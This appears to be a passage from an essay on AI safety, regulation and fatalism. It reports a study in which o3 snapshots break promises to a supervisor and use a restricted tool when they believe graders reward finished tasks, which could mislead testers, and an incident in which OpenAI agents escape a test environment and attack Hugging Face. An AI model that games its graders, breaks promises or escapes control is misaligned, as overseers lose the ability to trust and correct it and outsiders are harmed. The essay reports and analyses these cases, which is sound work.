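The researchers then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that an early snapshot broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finished tasks, and 24 per cent if it had learned that they reward honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

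These snapshots are not the o3 that people used, and the size of the trend varied from one coding test to another, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a released model breaks promises. The two lower figures are more worrying, because anyone who had tested the model only while it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent, and might have concluded that training was making it more honest. Further training against bad behaviour may mislead testers in the same way, because it can teach a model what graders reward without changing anything else.

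Customers are in no better position to notice. They pay for finished tasks and good test results, and a reward-seeking model can supply both.

### Whether RLHF made the race worse

The main criticism of RLHF is that it succeeded commercially. If safety researchers made chatbots fit to sell, they helped attract the money that now drives the AI race. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, responded two months after ChatGPT's launch in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that researchers need to get simple methods working before they can study harder problems, and that many of the more ambitious alignment proposals use the same parts. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also feared that holding it back would hide how capable the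 models already were and make later progress more sudden. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One commenter on the post replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, the easy access and the improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. Neither could measure how much the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought powerful AI forward, but their guesses were closer than their arguments had suggested. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen.

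In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture objected to the reasoning itself. It argued that few people were working at the frontier before ChatGPT, so nobody should assume that someone else would soon have had the same idea. For example, the trick of making a model reason step by step took years to spread beyond a small circle of enthusiasts. Conjecture also argued that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own, and that a small gain early in exponential growth has large effects later.

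The point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If a discovery arrives a month early and nothing else changes, every later milestone arrives only a month early too. To do greater damage, the discovery has to raise the rate of growth, for instance by drawing in investors. ChatGPT did draw them in, so the commenter's argument about money is more serious. But Christiano's defence also reduces the credit for inventing RLHF. If others would soon have invented it, inventing it first did only a little good, and its value depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

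In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) raised a different problem that would remain even if alignment succeeded. He called alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products acceptable to consumers, governments and the press. The same techniques can make an AI system serve anybody, and he expected armies and intelligence agencies to develop less restrained versions. The Pentagon's reported request for a model that rarely refuses suggests that they will. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for protecting society from the dangerous technologies that AI systems could help people invent. Nielsen feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction more likely, though he said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

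He may be right about the balance of effort, but this objection contradicts the view that safety research is futile, because research that changes nothing can't speed up a race.

### What companies will and will not pay for

A developer that cares only about profit will pay for safety work when customers would notice the failures it prevents and can switch to a competitor. These failures include ignoring instructions, inventing facts and insulting people. They should increasingly include AI agents damaging a customer's files or leaking its data, since few businesses would give important work to a system that does this.

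The same developer will spend too little where the harm falls on outsiders or appears long after the sale. It has a reason to resist changes that make its product less absorbing, even if users would be better off. It also has little reason to fund the work that Nielsen thinks is most neglected, such as defences against misuse of other companies' systems, or stronger public institutions that might restrain it. Reputation, lawsuits and the principles of its staff can push a real company to do more, but less dependably than sales do.

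Companies have a commercial reason to look for hidden faults such as reward-seeking, but may have less reason to fix them. A developer wants to know about these faults because a model that games its grader may also cheat customers, and OpenAI helped carry out the o3 study and published it on its own website. But measuring a fault costs far less than fixing it. If the fix meant discarding a successful training run or accepting a model that finished fewer tasks, the alignment tax would be high, and a company in a close race would have good reason to wait until its rivals had to accept the same loss.

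## Laws, lawsuits and public campaigns

A developer that won't pay for a safety measure when its rivals don't may still accept a law that makes them all pay. Bill Hibbard called for laws of that kind in 2003. Someone who accepts the inevitability premise would expect such laws not to pass, because the companies can outspend their critics and governments want the technology for themselves. The longest test so far has been in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by its governor's count.

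### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to take precautions before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

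Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The Markup (2024) reported Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in a letter claiming that vague wording could "kill California tech". Trade associations argued that the federal government should handle AI safety, but The Nation (2024) pointed out that Republicans were promising to block meaningful federal rules. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical".

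The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred Hollywood stars. Elon Musk endorsed it without much enthusiasm. Anthropic first asked for extensive changes, above all less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made amendments, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. A YouGov poll reported by Fortune (2024) found that nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported it.

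Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He had a point about small models, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. But that is a reason to widen the bill, yet the law he signed a year later imposes its main duties on fewer companies.

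### What SB 53 kept and lost

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on it in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; main duties only if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million |
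| Safety standard | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer publishes its own safety framework and must follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Oversight | A new state board | The emergency services office collects reports; the attorney general enforces |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the computing cost | $1 million per violation |

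Large developers must also publish a risk summary with each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects some employees who report dangers. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without such a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The main business groups opposed it or demanded changes.

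They got many of the changes in the last weeks before the vote. Legislators removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed the list of incidents that a developer must report, in several cases to those that hurt someone. The San Francisco Public Press noted that New York's bill, by contrast, covered hacking that had only the potential for serious harm.

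SB 53 still requires a developer to keep its own promises, but the developer can change them at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, for example, though it does make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

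In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. When a model deceives its developer, the incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

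Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress on his record at the time, and nobody can know whether a yearly audit would have found the flaw the agents used. But the state learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI had let in on its own terms. One of those terms was that they would not examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept such terms.

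The attack changed the politics considerably. Within weeks OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to draw up recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors stationed inside companies, and kill switches. Much of this had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer California laws that set standards for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. California has not announced any fines under SB 53.

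### Other states and Washington

New York's RAISE Act went through similar bargaining. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and its requirements begin in January 2027.

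Illinois then went further than either. Its law, SB 315, requires third-party audits from January 2028, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it, according to the legal site Terms.Law (2026). Illinois thus adopted audits within about a year of California's legislators striking them out of their own bill in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in both states, which suggests that a weak first law can be worth having.

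The federal government has tried several times to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and threats can make a state retreat. Colorado, for example, had passed a law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, and in May 2026 the governor signed what Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, calls a substantially narrowed version.

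Two draft bills in Congress would override state AI laws and create federal duties. The House draft, which appeared in June, would suspend state laws aimed at AI model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would create a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That blocking power is stronger than anything in state law, so safety campaigners could reasonably accept the override in exchange for it. Neither draft had become law by early December, and the state laws still stand.

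### Whether regulation protects the leaders or helps their rivals

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than startups can, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Fortune (2024) noted that many people were suspicious when Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator attacked SB 1047, saying it would protect the market leaders from competition. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* replied that all the major AI companies were lobbying against the bill or belonged to organisations that were.

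That was a good reply in 2024, but it is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic support some of the rules. A better reply is that SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that it spared smaller developers, citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. They may be right about the danger from small developers, but a law that burdens only the largest companies does little to protect them from competition. That worry would be more serious under a licensing system like the one in Hibbard's draft.

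The other objection is that regulation gives foreign rivals the lead. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would "weaken the United States' position as the global leader in technology". This is hard to believe of a law like SB 53, because a company can write a safety framework and report accidents without giving up any computing power. China also regulates its developers, and since 2023 it has made them submit public chatbots for official review.

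If the United States alone limited the speed of AI development, its companies would lose some of their lead, and Chinese developers would have little reason to slow down by as much. This is why MIRI wants a treaty that starts with the United States and China. A state can also require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, but it has little control over a model that anyone can download for free.

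### Armies and the law

These laws mostly concern commercial AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The Act justifies this exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better place for rules on the use of force. A general-purpose model sold to the public still has to comply, even if armies buy it too. But the Act does not regulate what an army does with the model, so it does not address the fatalist's worry that AI will be built for war.

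SB 53 has a similar gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which is close to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic's court cases won't fill the gap either, since they concern the government's power to punish a supplier, not how AI is used in war.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons. The talks require consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A similar resolution passed one of its committees by 156 votes to 5 in November 2025, but this time the United States also voted against it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The majority could write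 one without the great powers, as other countries did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would put pressure on the states most likely to build these weapons, but it wouldn't bind them.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

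The missing text matters because "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that an officer switched the system on that morning. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. That agreement was narrower, but each side can quote it to the other. Still, the 2026 talks show that both leaders see some advantage in restraint, or in appearing to favour it.

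### Public opinion and election money

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. They included people who agree on little else, such as Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

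The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That is consistent with the institute's poll, which one might otherwise discount because the institute was campaigning for the ban.

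Voters can support a rule by four to one and still choose their representatives on other grounds, which is presumably one reason Newsom felt able to veto SB 1047. The AI industry takes advantage of this by spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. By February 2026 Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections.

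Some AI companies and their employees also fund the other side, though with less money. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards. Mission Local found that Wiener's campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This division in the industry makes it easier to pass a law, but it also means that campaigners for regulation partly depend on people whose companies the rules would restrain.

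### The cases of November 2026

The most ambitious attempts to restrain developers are now in court, and they have yet to win anything.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force |
| RAISE Act | Signed; duties begin in January 2027 |
| Illinois audits | Enacted; begin in January 2028 |
| Federal overrides of state law | None passed |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way |
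| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Filed 12 November |
| California against OpenAI | Filed 16 November |

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The commission is using existing powers, so it doesn't need to wait for Congress.

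The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Those statements are awkward for the defendants, but judges are usually reluctant to shut down a whole line of business under a general consumer law, particularly when legislators have just passed a specific law that allows it to continue.

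California's suit against OpenAI is narrower and has a better chance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which makes the motive premise a legal allegation. The state is suing under old, general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee gained the power in 2025 to halt releases. That power was little use here because the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them.

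The penalties alone would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. At $2,500 per violation, a billion dollars in penalties would take 400,000 violations, though courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more, and the state is asking for one. During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, citing the complaint, that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

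## Whether a likely bad outcome justifies doing nothing

Many of the current bills and lawsuits may fail. Even if the fatalist is right that AI will mostly serve profit and war, it takes a further argument to justify giving up. Philosophers have criticised versions of that argument for more than two thousand years.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers called one version of the argument for doing nothing the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), gives the example of a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover with or without a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, a doctor won't save him. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

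The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he had to answer the argument that fate makes action pointless. He accepted that some outcomes might be fixed whatever anyone does, such as the day on which Socrates will die. But other outcomes depend on what somebody does. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". The wrestler Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

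AI built for profit or war resembles Milo's match, which needed an opponent, more than Socrates' death, because it needs investors, engineers and officials who sign contracts. Even a perfect forecast of it would be a forecast of what those people will do. Cicero points out that the idle argument can be made without the word "fate", by saying instead that "you will recover" has always been either true or false. That version is just as bad, because a prediction can be true even when the event depends on what people do.

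Chrysippus did not convince Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, who thought that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the man calls a doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Carneades concluded that not everything happens by fate. The man can decide whether to call a doctor without settling that dispute, because he doesn't know what he is fated to do, and his deliberation is one of the causes of what he does. A more practical limit of Chrysippus's reply is that it shows only that calling a doctor can help, not that this doctor can cure this disease. A fatalist about AI can therefore drop the logical argument and use evidence about AI to argue that nothing we do will help.

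### When "someone else will" is true

Replaceability is the most common argument of this kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) through an imaginary chemist, George, who has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older man says the laboratory will carry on without George. If he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

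If only results count, George should apparently accept the job, because he would support his family and slow the weapons' development. A safety researcher who joins a leading AI company to keep out someone more reckless reasons in much the same way.

How true it is that "someone else will do the work" depends on who else is available. Suppose an engineer turns down a two-year post at a weapons company. The company takes three months to replace her with an engineer who works at 90 per cent of her speed. In the remaining 21 months he does what she would have done in about 19, so the project loses about five months' work out of 24. It would lose almost nothing if a hundred equally good people were waiting, and might lose nearly all 24 months if only a few people in the world could do the job.

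This calculation leaves out the side effects of her choice. Jonathan Glover (1975) argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that these are often the best answer to the weapons scientist's excuse. A scientist who cares about being useful can look for more valuable research, which the person who gets the job instead might not have done. Refusing on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues. It also lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job meaning to work slowly has to keep up a deception for years, which may damage the rest of his life.

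Glover admitted that these effects do not always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence, whereas people would notice if Bertrand Russell refused. The effect on colleagues also depends on whether they know the reason for the refusal, and security officers made sure that Joseph Rotblat's colleagues did not know his.

Williams also thought George would be wrong to take the job, but he didn't rely on side effects, which he considered too uncertain. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons. Williams wrote that it attacks George's integrity to tell him to give that up because another man's plans have changed which choice would have the best results.

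Glover was suspicious of this. He thought a person could care too much about keeping their own hands clean when others would suffer for it, and he recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel pulls a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. George doesn't seem as selfish as she is, but Glover is right that one person's integrity can leave other people worse off.

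Even where replaceability holds, it might excuse George for taking the job, but it can't excuse someone for doing nothing about the weapons, because nobody else is waiting to do the work that person leaves undone. If companies and armies really will pay only for profit and military power, work for the general public will be short of people and money, and whoever does it will be unusually hard to replace. Replaceability is also too broad an excuse for doing harm. It would excuse a hired killer, because, as Glover pointed out, there is always somebody willing to be one.

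### Small shares of a large harm

Another excuse people give is that their own part is too small to matter. Glover tested this excuse by imagining a village where 100 unarmed people are sitting down to lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. The following week they have some qualms about this. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose all their food again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

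In Glover's example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers, instead of each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The villagers lose as much food either way, and each bandit still takes the equivalent of one lunch. Glover concluded that where harm builds up by degrees, each person has done a fraction of it, however thinly it is spread. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a thousandth of a system for spying on a whole population has still done some harm, even if no citizen could detect her part.

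Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing up results in this way. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each is credited with an equal share of five lives, the fifth person seems right to stay, even if he could have left to save someone else who then dies. Kagan asks instead how likely one person's act is to change the result.

His main example is a supermarket that orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but every twenty-fifth triggers a new crate. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken. More generally, suppose *n* people's acts bring a total benefit *g* and a total harm *B*, and one unknown act among them triggers all the harm. The expected value of each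 act is then (*g* − *B*)/*n*. If the harm is greater than the benefit, each act has a negative expected value, even though most of the acts don't trigger the harm.

Refusals can work in the same way. A laboratory might replace the first 24 researchers who turn it down and cancel the project when it loses the twenty-fifth. "Someone else will" is then true for 24 of the researchers and false for one, and nobody can tell beforehand who that one will be. But this reasoning fails for people who know that there are far too few refusals to stop the project. Kagan imagines a light over the butcher's counter that stays green while a purchase is harmless. The physicists who boycotted missile defence had a similar sign that their refusals would make no difference, since the programme had ten proposals for every one it could fund.

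### A small chance of changing a large outcome

The same method applies to campaigns. Suppose a new autonomous weapon has a 90 per cent chance of spreading around the world, and would kill a million people over several decades if it did. A campaign for a treaty would cost $20 million and lower that chance to 89.9 per cent. The campaign would very probably fail, but lowering the chance of a million deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save 1,000 lives on average, at $20,000 each.

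This result does not depend on the 90 per cent figure. A campaign that lowered the chance from 50 to 49.9 per cent would save just as many lives on average.

A critic can reply that the money has better uses. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so $20 million would save about 4,000 people. To match that, the treaty campaign would have to lower the risk by 0.4 points, four times as much as in the example. This is a good reason to give the money to malaria programmes instead of a campaign about AI, but it doesn't show that nothing is worth doing.

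The 0.1 is also open to question. Kagan could calculate his 1 in 25 from the size of a crate, but there is no similar way to calculate the odds for a treaty. If the true figure is 0.001, the campaign saves ten lives on average, at $2 million each, and nobody can tell by thinking hard which figure is right. Large stakes make the problem worse, because an enthusiast can multiply an invented probability by a big enough disaster and justify almost any expense.

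Campaigners can partly deal with this by looking at how often similar efforts have succeeded, saying exactly which decision they hope to change and who makes it, and stopping if they make no progress. If a campaign would not be worthwhile with an estimate ten times smaller, they have a reason to seek better evidence before spending much. The fatalist has a similar difficulty, because the case for doing nothing needs the effect to be zero or very close to it, and nobody can measure an effect of exactly zero any more than one of 0.1 points.

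Action can also make matters worse. Critics say safety research did this by making chatbots fit to sell. Suppose the treaty campaign has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.3 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 0.2, perhaps by alarming a government into building the weapon sooner. On average, the campaign again lowers the risk by 0.1 points (0.18 − 0.08). If the chance of backfiring rises to 60 per cent, the two effects cancel out. Above that, the campaign would raise the risk on average and should not go ahead. Campaigners should therefore find out how a plan could go wrong before starting.

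### How pessimism can cause the failure it predicts

Unlike in these examples, the chance that a campaign needing many participants will succeed often depends on what people think that chance is. Imagine a company with 1,000 engineers that will drop a military contract if 400 of them sign a public refusal. Seven hundred would like it to drop the contract, but signing could harm their careers. Of these, 200 will sign regardless of the chance of success, 300 will sign only if they think it is at least 50%, and 200 only if they are nearly certain of success.

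| Shared estimate of success | Engineers who sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | The company drops the contract |
| 30% | 200 | The company keeps it |

The engineers want the same things and face the same employer in both rows. If they all expect to lose, they do, and the pessimists can then say they were right, but mild hope is enough for them to win comfortably.

Glover described a version of this that unfolds over time, which he called a spiral. When a small political party loses votes, people think it has less chance, so fewer vote for it next time. A currency can collapse the same way when buyers lose confidence. Votes for a losing side may therefore matter later. Glover considered the objection that nobody will be more hopeful about a party because it got 8,341,692 votes instead of 8,341,691. He replied, as in the beans example, that an effect too small to notice is still part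 of a total that people do notice. He also admitted that we rarely know where a spiral begins or how fast it will go.

Organisers can get around the problem by collecting signatures in private and publishing them only when they have 400. An engineer then risks much less by signing a petition that fails, so her decision depends less on whether she expects it to succeed. But if only 300 of the 1,000 had wanted to drop the contract, neither this method nor greater confidence would have produced 400 signatures, and the pessimists would have been correct.

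### Evidence on doom and effort

How often this happens with AI is an open question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people were shown news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That answers the common complaint that talk of doom distracts from present harms, but the experiments measured worry, which doesn't necessarily lead people to act.

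Climate researchers have measured effort more directly. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented alarming facts to arouse negative emotions, and it raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the interventions, including the alarming one, led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer.

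Being frightened is different from believing nothing can be done. In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), Mayer and Smith used international survey data and found that people who believed climate change cannot be stopped were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to reduce emissions. A survey can't show whether the belief or the unwillingness came first, and some people may have adopted the belief because it spared them the expense.

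An experiment on elections comes closer to showing cause and effect. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that forecasts expressed as a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. This is some evidence that people make less effort when an outcome seems inevitable. It also suggests that people who are sure their side will win may stay at home too. In the example of the 1,000 engineers, some of the 500 might not bother to sign if they all thought success was certain.

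*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples, mostly from health research, and found that frightening messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. This research suggests that "this will probably go badly" and "there is nothing you can do" have different effects on an audience, so a speaker who has evidence only for the first should not add the second. None of it shows that a pessimist about AI should keep quiet or pretend to be hopeful.

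### Futility as a political argument

Claims that reform is pointless are much older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three types. He called them perversity (the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want), futility (it will change nothing important) and jeopardy (it will endanger something valuable that people already have).

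One of Hirschman's examples of futility concerns the right to vote. As European countries extended it to more people, the Italian social theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would go on ruling whatever the constitution said. Hirschman thought that people usually make futility arguments too early. They see that a reform has not yet worked as promised and declare that a law of society will always prevent it from working. He also thought that Mosca and Pareto had helped prepare the way for fascism by ridiculing Italy's young democracy, in which case their prediction was partly self-fulfilling.

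Critics often argue both perversity, that a reform can make things much worse, and futility, that no reform can change anything. Hirschman noticed that these arguments conflict, because society must be easy to disturb for the first to be true and very hard to disturb for the second. Leach noticed the same conflict in the AI industry's testimony to the Senate.

An argument can fit one of Hirschman's types and still be right. Some reforms are futile, and a critic who points this out can save people a lot of trouble. Hirschman also found that reformers have a matching habit of claiming that history is on their side, which can make effort seem equally unnecessary. But his examples are a good reason to ask anyone who calls an effort futile exactly what will cancel it out.

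### "Death with Dignity"

A person can be almost sure of failure and still think it worth trying. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a post in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. The title was partly an April Fools' joke, but the forecast was serious. He feared that AI would escape everyone's control, not that it would serve profit or war, but both forecasts raise the question of what to do when the outlook is nearly hopeless.

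He proposed that people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 999. One bit of progress makes the odds 2 to 999, a chance of only 0.2 per cent. Ten bits make them 1,024 to 999, a chance of 51 per cent. The tenth bit alone raises the chance from 34 to 51 per cent.

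Early work can look worthless on this scale even when later work needs it to succeed. The scale can also make a contribution look bigger than it is. Someone who doubles a one-in-a-million chance scores a full bit but adds only another one in a million. To decide between AI work and malaria nets, we need to know how much the work changes the chance itself, including through any later progress it makes possible.

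Yudkowsky also wanted to help people face a bad forecast. He thought people who can't bear one tend to assume that some convenient miracle will happen and plan as if it already had, which leaves them badly placed to use any real luck that comes along. He didn't want despair to drive anyone into rash schemes either.

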